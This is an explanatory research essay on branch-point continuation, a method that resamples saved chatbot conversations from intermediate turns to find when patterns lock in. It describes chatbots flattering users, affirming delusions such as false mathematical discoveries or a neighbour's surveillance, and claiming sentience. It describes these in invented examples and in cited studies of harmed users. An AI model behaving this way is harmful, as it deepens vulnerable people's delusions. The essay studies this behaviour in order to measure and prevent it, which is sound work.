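# Branch-point continuation: finding the turn at which a conversational pattern becomes locked in

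## What resuming a conversation from its middle can show

Branch-point continuation is a method for finding when, in a long conversation with an AI chatbot, some behaviour became hard to avoid. A researcher cuts off a saved dialogue partway, lets it continue from there many times, and then repeats this from later cuts. In some runs the original chatbot carries on, while in others a different chatbot, a different user, or both take over. If the same behaviour keeps coming back from some point onward, whoever continues, the likely cause is the conversation so far, and that point is where the behaviour became hard to avoid.

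In an invented example, a man asks a chatbot about prime numbers. By exchange 4 (an exchange is one user message and the reply to it), he has mentioned a pattern that he thinks nobody has noticed. The chatbot calls the pattern striking in exchange 7, and in exchange 10 it assures him that he has made a discovery professional mathematicians missed. Real logs contain more serious cases, including one in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of them discussed supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics with the chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote at length in the voice of a prophet. When did the ending of such a conversation become unavoidable? Anyone who reads the log backwards will feel that it was coming all along. In the invented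 example, would a cooler reply at exchange 9, or at exchange 5, still have changed the conversation's course?

### Three explanations for exchange 10

The model may tend to drift into praise on this sort of topic with nearly anyone, and the drift may just happen to become noticeable around exchange 10. Models differ in where they drift. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics and placed the replies in a numerical space where similar texts lie close together. Each model's closing replies clustered in their own region, whatever the topic.

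The pattern may also come from the user's pressure. If the man asks again and again whether his discovery is real and takes every doubt as an insult, almost any model would give way. A user's latest message can matter a great deal, at least in simulation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran conversations between chatbots and language models playing psychologically vulnerable users. When they substituted a calmer version of the user message just before a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply, the chatbot's new reply was far less concerning.

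The remaining possibility is that the accumulated history now drives the assistant's replies. The transcript holds nine exchanges in which the assistant has grown steadily warmer about the pattern, and a model continuing from there would respond in the same way even if the user had stopped pushing. This would be path dependence, where later outcomes depend on the conversation's earlier course even if the present situation looks the same. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, reports something similar in small open models.

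Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the cause is the model's tendency, the developer has to retrain or replace the model. If the user's pressure is enough to sway any model, the safeguard has to recognise that pressure. If the cause is the conversation's history, starting a new conversation might help more than either. The explanations also overlap, because the model and the user wrote the history together.

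### What a researcher can run again

A chat model without outside memory carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model gives it the whole transcript, which consists of the operator's instructions followed by every message in order, each labeled as user or assistant. From that text the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Only the text changes during the conversation, while the network stays the same. So anyone who has the transcript up to exchange 6 can return the model to that point, provided the log contains everything the model received, which saved logs do not always do.

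The prefix is the part of the dialogue that the researcher keeps unchanged. A different model can continue from it, because the earlier replies are labeled only "assistant" and the new model can receive them as if they were its own. Researchers call this practice prefilling. A prefix is own-text if the continuing model wrote its assistant messages and foreign-text if another author did. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, used foreign-text prefixes from real ChatGPT conversations. At each user message, they gave other models the conversation up to that point, and each model wrote one reply.

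Researchers can also edit what the model reads. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models follow long dialogues, compares three kinds of history: one that the model wrote itself, a fixed one from GPT-5.5, and the user's messages with the assistant's content removed. On one type of task, models usually did better with either of the other two than with their own history, which suggests that their own earlier replies were hurting their performance.

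Because the software draws words at random from the model's probabilities, the same prefix can lead to a different reply each time. If a researcher resumes the prime-number conversation after exchange 6 and the chatbot talks the man down, that shows little more than that it can happen. Replaying the conversation fifty times from that point would show how often it happens. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran every combination of simulated user and chatbot three times for this reason.

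But nobody can return the man to exchange 6. He remembers what came after, he may have told his family about the discovery, and deliberately leading him through it again would be wrong. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) states that an experiment which manipulated chatbot behaviour to study delusions in people would be unethical. A resumed conversation therefore needs a stand-in for him, usually a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to write the user's messages. Researchers can instead reuse the man's recorded messages, but these stop making sense as soon as the new replies differ from the old ones.

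In *PivotOPD* (2026), language models attempted household tasks in a text-based simulator, and replaying the recorded actions reproduced the recorded outcome in all 420 runs. Researchers can't check a person's replies this way, so when a conversation is resumed with a stand-in for the user, anything it suggests about the user's part is a finding about the stand-in.

### Why the transcript alone does not settle it

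The three explanations would produce similar transcripts, so they are hard to tell apart by reading transcripts, even a great many, without resuming any of the conversations.

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tracked 14 behaviours that make a chatbot seem human, such as claiming to have feelings, a body or a personal history. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 conversations with each of four models from 2024, all since succeeded: itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Every conversation ran for five exchanges, which the study counts as five turns. Three language models acted as judges, scoring whether each of 13 behaviours was present, and at least two had to agree. The study measured the other behaviour, use of first-person pronouns, with a simple count.

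For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the first exchange. When a reply showed human-like behaviour, the next reply was more likely to show some too. This tendency was strongest for the rarer behaviours, such as claims to have feelings or a body.

The nine-of-14 result is a good reason to test models over several exchanges, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, but only weak evidence that anything builds up during a conversation. A rare behaviour, once it occurs, may set a pattern, as they suggest, but a model with a fixed tendency would also produce late first appearances. If a behaviour has a flat 20% chance of appearing in any reply, regardless of what came before, about 70% of the five-exchange conversations in which it appears will show it for the first time after the opening exchange. The share stays above half for any flat chance below roughly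 48% per reply.

The clustering is also ambiguous. The behaviours were most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching, and less common in those about careers or planning a trip. If these conversations are pooled, a human-like reply is weak evidence that the topic is friendship or life coaching, where the next reply is more likely to be human-like anyway. The user could equally be responsible, since someone who asks a chatbot about its childhood in exchange 2 may ask about its feelings in exchange 3. Or the model may be matching its own earlier words, which is the explanation by history.

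Moore and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with real users. Declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers allow that such messages may keep people talking, but also that people who talk for longer may eventually get to them.

Statistical models can partly show how earlier messages in a conversation influence later ones. Mehta and colleagues fitted a model to more than 390,000 messages from 19 users, in which each message endorsing a delusion has an effect on later messages that then fades. The model allows users and chatbots to affect each other's later messages and their own. The users' effect on the chatbot was strong but brief, halving in about half a chatbot message. The chatbot's effect on itself took about two and a half of its messages to halve and was, on average, the largest of the four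 effects. A version without the chatbot's effect on users fitted the data clearly worse.

This evidence somewhat favors the conversation's history as the explanation, and it is probably the best anyone has obtained from transcripts alone. But the paper notes that dependence over time does not prove causation, since something unrecorded could be driving both parties. A long stretch on a topic where the chatbot tends to endorse delusions anyway would look much like the chatbot influencing itself. As a next step, Mehta and colleagues propose evaluations that replay real conversations or use simulated users trained on them.

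### The design, step by step

1. Choose the branch points. A branch point is the place in the saved dialogue, counted in completed exchanges, from which new exchanges will start. For the prime-number conversation these might be every exchange from 4 to 9, plus a fresh conversation for comparison.
2. Choose who continues. The original chatbot can go on with a simulated version of the man, or with a more sceptical simulated user. A different chatbot can take over with either of them. Any such replacement is a participant swap.
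3. Sample. From each branch point, each pair of participants generates many continuations, meaning new exchanges that follow the prefix. They should all be the same length, or some branches will have had more time to go astray.
4. Score. Before any of this runs, the researcher writes down what counts as the pattern, for instance "the reply tells the user that he has discovered something experts missed". A judge applies the rule to the new exchanges only, because a late prefix may already contain the pattern.
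5. Compare. The share of continuations that show the pattern, for one branch point and one pair, is the recurrence rate.

If the recurrence rate is high whenever the original chatbot takes part, even in a fresh conversation, and low with other chatbots, the model's tendency is the natural explanation. If the rate depends on which simulated user is chosen, the user is the cause. If the rate starts low for every pair in a fresh conversation and climbs as the branch point moves later, the conversation history seems to be the cause. Real results will presumably be messier, with the rate climbing early for one chatbot and hardly at all for another.

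### First appearance, greatest change and lock-in

The method is meant to find only the last of these, which is easily confused with the others. Suppose the conversation is resumed with the original chatbot and a simulated version of the man, and the pattern recurs in 10% of runs from exchange 4, 15% from exchange 6, 55% from exchange 7, 75% from exchange 8 and 90% from exchange 9. The pattern first appears in the log at exchange 10, but the recurrence rate rises most at exchange 7, when the chatbot called the pattern striking.

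The lock-in turn is the earliest branch point from which the recurrence rate stays above a set threshold for every pair of participants tested, even though the rate is low for those same pairs in a fresh conversation. With a threshold of 80%, exchange 9 is a candidate, one exchange before the pattern first appears. If another chatbot still talks the man down half the time from there, exchange 9 no longer qualifies, and the conversation may have no lock-in turn. The result also depends on which participants are tested. Three chatbots with the same weakness for flattery could make a conversation look locked in when a fourth would have broken the pattern.

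A pattern can also appear early and then go away. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted their 810 simulated conversations by how risk developed, and in one of the four groups the chatbot's behaviour grew more concerning and then improved. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (2026) describes software that predicts when an online discussion will end in a personal attack and allows for this kind of recovery. At each tense moment, the software simulates ten possible next comments and withholds its warning if at least seven of them suggest recovery. This is a small branch-point test in which each continuation is one comment long.

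### How close anyone has come

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run all five steps on saved conversations with real users. The nearest is probably *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which studies software agents working through linked tasks such as a series of purchases. One model handled roughly the first 25, 50 or 75% of the sessions, and then a second model took over with the full history. Compared with the same model working from its own history, the second model tended to pick up the first model's reasoning and search habits. The study includes the branch points, the change of model and the comparison, but it has no user to replace. It also measures how far habits shift and does not test whether one particular pattern comes back for every pair.

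Other studies have the missing parts, but none combines them. Weilnhammer and colleagues continued conversations with a simulated user, but from only one branch point in each conversation and always with the same chatbot. Huang and colleagues gave real conversations to many models but stopped after a single reply.

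## Defining and measuring the lock-in turn

The five steps leave the researcher to decide such things as how many new exchanges to generate, how high the recurrence rate must be, and how many runs are enough. Each choice can shift the lock-in turn by a few exchanges, and careless choices can lead the researcher to identify a lock-in turn in a conversation where no pattern locked in.

### The recurrence rate

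Let k be the branch point, so that the prefix holds the first k exchanges of the saved dialogue. Let c be the pair that continues, for instance the original chatbot with a new simulated user. Let H, the horizon, be the number of new exchanges that the pair generates. Then:

r(k, c) = the probability that the pattern appears at least once in exchanges k + 1 to k + H, when pair c continues from the first k exchanges.

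The researcher estimates this probability by sampling n continuations and dividing x, the number that show the pattern, by n. A fresh conversation is the case k = 0, where the simulated user also has to write the opening message. Its instructions must name the topic, because otherwise the conversation may be about something else and a low rate would be uninformative.

The words "at least once" make the measure a rate per continuation, which differs from the rate per reply and rises with H. The main test by Huang and colleagues stops after one reply, but in an additional test they resumed 270 conversations for three more exchanges, with a simulated user that saw only the conversation so far. Where a model's first reply had broken one of their design requirements, its next three replies broke the same requirement in 69.1%, 67.4% and 67.5% of cases. The chance of at least one violation in those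 three replies is about 69% if the same conversations go wrong every time, and about 97% if the violations are independent.

Huang and colleagues think the rate stays at 68% because the users' queries keep eliciting the violation. That may be right, but the prefix in every case already contained a violation. Without continuations from a first reply to the same query without a violation, the model's own initial violation could explain the figure equally well.

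If the judge scored the prefix as well as the new exchanges, the lock-in turn could never fall later than the pattern's first appearance, because every continuation from that turn would count as showing the pattern. The judge may still need to read the prefix for context, since a reply such as "yes, exactly as you suspected" means little without it. In that case the researcher can mark where the new exchanges begin and check on a sample whether hiding the prefix changes the scores.

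### The lock-in turn

Let C be the set of pairs tested, τ the threshold and b a ceiling for fresh conversations. The lock-in turn is the smallest k for which

r(j, c) > τ for every pair c in C and every branch point j from k onward,

provided that r(0, c) < b for every pair c in C.

The clause "every branch point from k onward" keeps a brief spike from counting as lock-in. Bulut (2026) used a similar rule in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, after cutting off small models' attempts at mathematics problems and sampling new continuations from each cut. A cut counted as a breakthrough only if at least 75% of its continuations solved the problem and the next cut also reached that level.

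Because every pair must meet the threshold, the result depends on the most resistant pair. The condition on fresh conversations is needed because some participants would produce the pattern anyway. If a flattering chatbot and an insistent user reach it in 85% of their fresh conversations, the rate may be above 80% at every branch point. Without the condition, the formula would then give exchange 0 as the lock-in turn, even though the conversation's history did not cause the pattern.

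The threshold is a matter of judgement. At a true rate of 0.8, one continuation in five escapes the pattern within the horizon, which some readers would not call locked in. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) resampled a model's mathematical reasoning 100 times from each sentence and treated the answer as settled only when more than 98% of the resamples agreed. A threshold that high would suit a claim that nothing could have changed the outcome. A threshold of 0.8 or even 0.5 may be more useful for deciding when a chatbot provider should step in.

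### Ruling out length

A late prefix differs from an early one in content, but it is also longer, and length alone can change how a model behaves. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compared eight models on tasks that the user revealed over several turns. Adding neutral clarification, which changed neither the task nor the correct answer, lowered accuracy by a further 4.43 percentage points, and the drop appeared in all eight models. Getting a task wrong is very different from encouraging a delusion, but a researcher can't assume that extra neutral text affects only task accuracy.

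To test whether conversation length explains the pattern, researchers can use a control prefix with the same number of exchanges, messages of similar length and neutral content. If the real prefix contains the original chatbot's replies, the neutral one should too. If the pattern appears often after the real prefix but seldom after the neutral one, length is not the explanation.

The effect of a conversation's length can also be mistaken for an effect of the prefix. With H = 5, a conversation resumed after exchange 8 runs to exchange 13, whereas a fresh conversation stops at exchange 5. If this pair drifts into the pattern around exchange 10 whatever came before, the fresh conversations would end too early to show it, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the pattern to the prefix.

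Bulut found the same problem with reasoning. One of his two models, Ministral-3 3B, seemed to have breakthroughs partway through its attempts. But when he raised the length limit for new continuations from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model solved the same problems starting from only the first 16 tokens of the original attempt. The apparent breakthroughs were the points where the rest of the solution became short enough to fit within the limit.

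He therefore compared each continuation with a fresh attempt of the same total length. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model met his rule for a prefix whose value a fresh start could not match. Long prefixes still helped, since continuing beat restarting in all nine comparisons where the lengths matched exactly. He tested only two small open models on mathematics, so we can't infer from this result how often conversations lock in. It does show that many apparent turning points can disappear when continuations are compared with fresh attempts of equal length.

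For conversations, the same comparison uses a fresh dialogue of k + H exchanges, and the judge scores only the last H. The condition r(0, c) < b should hold in this dialogue as well as in the short fresh conversation.

### An invented example

In a second invented conversation, a woman complains to a chatbot about noise from her neighbour. By exchange 5 she suspects the noise is deliberate, and in exchange 9 the chatbot states as fact that the neighbour is watching her. The saved dialogue runs for 14 exchanges. Any reply that presents the surveillance as real counts as an instance of the pattern.

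A researcher runs 40 continuations of five exchanges from each of six branch points, with four pairs. The threshold is 0.8 and the ceiling for fresh conversations is 0.2. The "original user" is a simulated version of the woman. The table shows how many of the 40 continuations show the pattern.

| Who continues | k = 0 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, original user | 3 | 6 | 14 | 31 | 38 | 39 |
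| New chatbot, original user | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 33 | 38 |
| Original chatbot, new user | 2 | 3 | 6 | 20 | 35 | 39 |
| Both new | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 30 | 38 |

All four pairs start with low counts. A count must be at least 33 to exceed 0.8. If the researcher had replaced only one participant at a time, the lock-in turn would be exchange 8, where the three counts are 38, 33 and 35. Adding the fourth pair, with both participants replaced, moves the lock-in turn to exchange 10, because that pair's count at exchange 8 is 30.

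Chance matters too. A count of 33 out of 40 gives an estimated rate of 0.825, but another 40 runs might easily give 29 or 36. The Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate behind such a count, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is x/n and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It behaves better near 0 and 1 than the simpler textbook formula. For 33 out of 40 it runs from about 0.68 to 0.91, so the true rate could well be below the threshold. For 38 out of 40 it runs from about 0.83 to 0.99. A stricter rule would require the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.8, which takes at least 37 out of 40. Exchange 8 then fails even with single replacements, and the lock-in turn is exchange 10 either way.

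This stricter rule makes a real lock-in easier to miss. If the true rate is 0.9 for all four pairs, each pair has about a 42% chance of reaching 37 out of 40, but the chance that all four do so is only about 3%. A study of this size would therefore nearly always miss a lock-in of that strength. With 200 continuations for each pair and branch point, the study would detect it about nine times in ten. A threshold of 0.98 would require even more continuations, because even a result of 40 out of 40 puts the lower end of the interval at only 0.91.

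Very small samples make the opposite mistake likely. Bulut began with four continuations per cut and a threshold of 75%. He notes that if the true success rate is 50%, at least three of four continuations will succeed 31% of the time. He ran four more continuations for the doubtful cases. These confirmed 13 of 16 candidate breakthroughs in one model and rejected the only candidate in the other.

Exchange 10 is also the last branch point in the table, so nobody has checked whether the rate stays high afterward. Bulut labelled such cases "terminal" and kept them separate. For the neighbour conversation, the obvious next step is to run the four pairs from exchange 12 as well.

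### The difference at exchange 6

The most informative column is probably k = 6, well before the lock-in turn. The original pair shows the pattern in 31 of 40 continuations. With a new chatbot, but the same transcript and simulated woman, the count drops to 12. Changing the chatbot at exchange 6 would therefore still have avoided the pattern in most runs, although continuations with the original pair alone might suggest that it was almost inevitable by then.

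When a new chatbot takes over at exchange 6, the pattern appears in 12 of 40 continuations, compared with one of the 40 conversations it starts fresh. If the controls for length and time show low rates, this difference is evidence that the transcript itself makes the pattern more likely, even for a model that did not write it. Replacing the simulated user instead leaves 20 cases, and replacing both leaves eight. At exchange 8, a new chatbot shows the pattern in 33 of 40 continuations. For someone deciding when to hand a troubling conversation to another model, the fact that this mostly stops working between exchanges 6 and 8 matters more than the lock-in turn.

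The gap between 31 and 12 has two possible causes that can't be told apart from the table. The original chatbot may be more inclined to agree with frightening suspicions, or it may follow this transcript more closely because it wrote half of it. The prefix is own-text for the original chatbot and foreign-text for the new one. Separating the two causes requires having both chatbots continue a prefix written by a third author, which is foreign-text for both.

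### What it costs

Six branch points, four pairs and 40 runs make 960 continuations. Each continuation has five exchanges, so the models write 4,800 new exchanges, or 9,600 messages, before the judge reads anything. Neutral prefixes for the five branch points after the start add 800 continuations.

To control for time, each pair can hold 40 fresh conversations of 15 exchanges, and the judge can score exchanges 1 to 5, 3 to 7, 5 to 9 and so on within each conversation. The first window also supplies the k = 0 column, so the control adds only 1,600 exchanges in total.

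Running more continuations from a single saved dialogue will locate its lock-in turn more precisely, but it will not show whether other dialogues behave the same way.

### Why logs with a bad ending always climb

Researchers usually pick a log because something went wrong in it. This guarantees a rising curve for the original pair, even if no turn in the conversation was special.

To see why, take an outcome at a fixed point, such as whether the chatbot treats the surveillance as real in exchange 14. Let M(k) be the probability of that outcome when the original pair continues from the first k exchanges. The pair could write many different versions of the next exchange, some of which raise the probability while others lower it. Averaged over all of them, weighted by how likely each is, the new probability equals the old one:

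average of M(k + 1), given the first k exchanges = M(k).

This must be true because M(k) already accounts for every possible next exchange. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. *BRIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, notes that the chance of a correct answer is also a martingale along a randomly sampled chain of reasoning, ending at 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

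Now suppose that 100 conversations have reached a point where the probability is 0.4. Half continue with a warm reply, which raises it to 0.6, and half with a cool reply, which lowers it to 0.2. The average is still 0.4. Eventually, 30 of the warm half and 10 of the cool half show the pattern. If a researcher collects only those 40 conversations, their average probability after the reply is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, because 30 of the 40 had the warm reply. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.5 only because of how the researcher chose the logs.

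In general, the expected rise at each step is the variance of the next probability divided by the present probability (here 0.04/0.4 = 0.1), so it can never be negative. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove the matching result for reasoning, which is that among attempts that end in the correct answer, the average chance of success never falls from one token to the next.

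Coin tosses show how misleading this can be. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the chance of getting at least eight heads starts at about 5%. If we keep only the sequences that succeed, the chance climbs from about 5% to 100% in every one. A person looking for the decisive moment would pick the toss with the largest jump, even though all ten tosses were alike.

The rise is certain only on average and from start to finish, so the curve for a single log can dip along the way. Bachmann and colleagues resampled correct solutions to competition problems by six open models from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the model, only 15% to 45% of the curves met their test for rising without a real drop. A dip is therefore no reason to doubt a selected log, and a steep climb doesn't prove that the log contains a turning point.

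The argument doesn't apply exactly to the table, for two reasons. First, a moving horizon of five exchanges changes the outcome slightly at each branch point, whereas the martingale property requires a fixed endpoint. To apply the argument strictly, the researcher would have to run every branch to the same exchange, which makes early branches longer. Second, a real woman wrote the messages in the log, but a simulated user writes the continuation. If the simulated user is calmer than she was, the probability measured at one exchange need not equal the average of its possible values at the next. Even so, a conversation chosen for its bad ending will tend to look increasingly hopeless as the branch point moves later, so this trend alone reveals little.

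The pairs with a replacement are the informative ones, since the original conversation's bad ending does not force a new chatbot's rate to reach 1. In the table, that rate rises from 1 out of 40 to 38 out of 40. Such a rise would mean that the text influences a model that had no part in writing it. The selected log may still be an extreme case. Branching some similar conversations that ended well, chosen without looking at their curves, would show how unusual it is.

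### Errors by the judge

Every count so far has assumed a perfect judge. Real judges, human or machine, miss some cases and raise false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of continuations with the pattern that the judge catches, and specificity is the share without it that the judge correctly clears. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how the two distort a rate:

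observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, a true rate of 0.9 gives an observed rate of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.77. The observed rate is below the threshold of 0.8 even though the true rate is above it. With this judge, the true rate must exceed about 0.94 before the observed rate exceeds 0.8, and even a true rate of 1 appears as 0.85. A pair that never shows the pattern will seem to show it in 5% of its fresh conversations.

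A researcher who knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the corrected rate is (0.77 − 0.05)/0.80 = 0.9. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction for language-model judges, with the error rates estimated from examples with known true labels. The divisor, 0.80, measures the judge's quality, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A small divisor magnifies errors in the observed rate.

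Participant swaps make the correction riskier, because a judge may find one chatbot's replies harder to score than another's. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B judge two smaller models' answers to biology questions. The judge's own quality score was 0.53 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but 0.18 on Gemma 3 12B's. He also reports a comparison in which applying one model's error rates to both made the better model appear worse with high confidence.

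The same problem could create a false difference between pairs. Suppose the new chatbot encourages the woman in subtler language, so that the judge's sensitivity for its replies is 0.65. If the true rate is 0.9 for both chatbots, the new one's observed rate is 0.59. Correcting it with the original chatbot's error rates gives about 0.68. The swap then seems to have weakened the pattern, even though the true rate didn't change. Each chatbot needs its own set of human-labeled replies, drawn from several branch points, since replies late in a conversation may be harder to score.

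Researchers should measure a judge's error rates on whole continuations, scored as they are in the study, because errors on single replies add up. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and a continuation counts as positive if any of its five replies is flagged. If the errors are independent, about 23% of harmless continuations will count as positive.

### Searching with fewer runs

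Testing every exchange of a long dialogue takes many continuations, but a coarse-to-fine search can reduce the number. In the neighbour example, testing six widely spaced branch points shows that the last pair crosses the threshold between exchanges 8 and 10. A further test at exchange 9 adds 160 continuations, for a total of 1,120, compared with 1,760 for testing every branch point from 0 to 10.

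Binary search needs even fewer tests, about six for 64 exchanges. Each test at the midpoint shows which half contains the crossing, and the search continues in that half. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* to find the first mistake in a model's solution. They kept the first half of the solution and had the model finish it several times. If any attempt reached the right answer, they assumed the first half was correct and searched the second; otherwise, they searched the first. This let them collect more than 1.5 million training labels without human annotators.

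Their method assumes that the sampled attempts never mislead, for instance by reaching the right answer from a faulty beginning. It also assumes that the situation changes only once, from sound to unsound. That is reasonable for a proof, where one wrong step usually spoils the rest, but conversations can recover. Suppose the recurrence rate is 0.9 at exchanges 6 and 7, falls to 0.3 at exchanges 8 and 9 after the chatbot suggests talking to a friend, and returns to 0.9 from exchange 10. A binary search that tests exchange 6 finds a high rate, rules out all later exchanges and reports exchange 6 or an earlier one, although the lock-in turn is exchange 10.

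Even in mathematics, it is doubtful that there is a single change from one state to another. Bulut found 148 intermediate states from which one to three of four attempts succeeded. When he doubled the number of attempts to eight, three to five still succeeded from 55 of these states. He takes such persistent middling rates as evidence against the single change that binary search depends on. The drops that Bachmann and colleagues found in successful solutions also count against it.

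A better search algorithm can handle the randomness but not the dips. In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) consider a row of coins, each at least as likely to land heads as the one before, and look for the point where the chance of heads crosses a target. Their method keeps a running estimate of how likely each position is to be that point, flips a coin near the middle of that estimate, updates it and repeats.

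In their experiments, this method beat ordinary binary search with repeated flips when there were about 1,000 or more coins, and it needed 2.3 times fewer flips for a billion coins. Few conversations have 1,000 exchanges, and their recurrence rates may not always rise from one turn to the next. For most logs, evenly spaced branch points with extra tests near the crossing are better because they leave a chance of seeing a recovery.

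### Change points, repeated tests and rules set in advance

Some researchers might prefer a change-point model, which estimates where a series of measurements shifts abruptly. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) uses one for the words of a model's answer. A change-point model finds the largest change, which for the original pair in the neighbour example comes at exchange 6, well before lock-in. Six branch points are also very few for estimating the position of the break and the levels before and after it. Because selected logs show a rise anyway, the change-point model should be compared with a model of a smooth rise as well as one with no change.

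The table contains 24 rates, so some will cross the threshold by chance. The definition protects well against this if the researcher tests the branch points from latest to earliest, in an order set beforehand. At each one, the researcher checks whether the lower end of the interval exceeds the threshold for every pair, and stops at the first failure. This keeps the chance of naming too early a lock-in turn at roughly 2.5% for the whole dialogue, without further correction. In the neighbour example, exchange 10 passes and exchange 8 fails, so the search ends at exchange 8.

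This protection covers one dialogue and one scoring rule. If a researcher tests 100 dialogues in which nothing locks in, two or three may still appear to have a lock-in turn. Trying several definitions of the pattern and keeping the one with the most striking result is worse, because readers can't tell how many definitions the researcher tried.

Most of these choices therefore belong in a plan that the researcher writes before generating any continuations. The plan should state the scoring rule, the horizon, both thresholds, the branch points, the pairs and the number of runs. It should also settle details such as whether to count a continuation in which the chatbot refuses to answer or the simulated user says goodbye after two exchanges. Excluding those runs could raise the recurrence rate a good deal, since a refusal or a goodbye may be how a conversation escapes the pattern.

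A small pilot can guide the plan, provided its continuations stay out of the final counts. Bulut set each rule in writing before seeing the results it would apply to. When some preliminary checks failed, he recorded them as failures and amended the plan openly.

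## Resampling studies of model reasoning and counselling chats

Branch-point continuation takes much of its technique from research on single models that write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is easier to resume than a conversation because one model wrote all of it. The researcher needs no stand-in for a human user and can have the same model continue from any point, hundreds of times if necessary. These studies have found sudden shifts in some texts and slow drift in others, which matters for a method that looks for a single turn.

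### Sampling at every token

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues studied answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. For each question, they generated one answer by always taking the most probable token. At every position in that answer, they listed up to ten tokens that had at least a 5% chance of coming next. They had the model finish the answer 30 times from each of these tokens, then used another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to extract the final answers.

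This gives an outcome distribution for every position t:

o(t) = the sum, over possible tokens w, of (probability of w at position t) × (distribution of final answers after w).

Suppose a chatbot starts its reply with "Yes" 70% of the time and "Actually" 30% of the time, and the pattern appears in 90% of continuations after "Yes" and 20% after "Actually". The rate at that position is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. This is the recurrence rate on a much finer scale. Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each completion by its own probability, but random sampling already produces likely completions more often, so a study of dialogues would do better to count every continuation equally.

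To look for sudden changes, they measured how far the distribution at each position was from the starting distribution. They then fitted a change-point model, which divides this series into straight-line segments. A slow drift can fit within one sloping segment, but a jump requires a break between two. They counted an answer as having a change point if the estimated odds of at least one break were above nine to one. They ran seven tasks with 30 questions each.

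| Task | Answers with a change point |
|---|---|
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Word problems in mathematics, multiple choice | 30% |
| Word problems in mathematics, free answer | 27% |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 43% |
| Questions that link several facts | 32% |
| Short stories with a choice of two endings | 7% |

Some of the changes were large. For one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every completion gave the answer as Mia Sara, who was born in a different year.

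The letters task has the most change points, but many are of little interest because the outcome stayed uncertain until the model wrote down its final answer. The equivalent in a conversation would be a jump at the exchange where the pattern first appears. In the coin task, the model was usually certain from the start, a case that the ceiling for fresh conversations rules out. The stories are the closest to open-ended conversation, and their outcomes changed gradually more often than those of any other task. The sample is only 30 stories by one old model, but it's a reason to doubt that a single reply usually decides how a conversation turns out.

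These percentages also depend on how the researchers tuned the model. At first it often found breaks in answers where hardly anything had changed, because rescaling each series magnified tiny movements. The researchers therefore adjusted the model's noise setting by hand and added a little random noise to the data.

A flat curve can also hide important alternatives. In a separate analysis, Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that the model would finish an answer without drawing a token that greatly shifted the outcome. The average was between 13% and 33% for every task, and 20% for the coin task, which had no change points. A recurrence rate averages over all possible next replies, so a few unusual replies might lead out of a pattern that looks fixed on average. Grouping the continuations by what their first new reply does may help identify these exceptions.

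The method used about a million tokens per answer, which cost roughly two dollars. The researchers found that 10 to 20 completions per token would have given nearly the same number of change points as 30. This suggests that relatively few runs can locate a large jump, although showing that a rate exceeds 0.8 takes far more.

### Removing a sentence

Tokens are an awkward unit for studying an argument, and Bogdan and colleagues worked with sentences instead. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model that DeepSeek released in early 2025, on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with an average of 144 sentences. They then compared two sets of 100 completions for each sentence. One set continued after the sentence, and the other started just before it, so that the model wrote something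 in its place. The sentence's counterfactual importance is

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer, given a replacement T that differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(answer, given S) ].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

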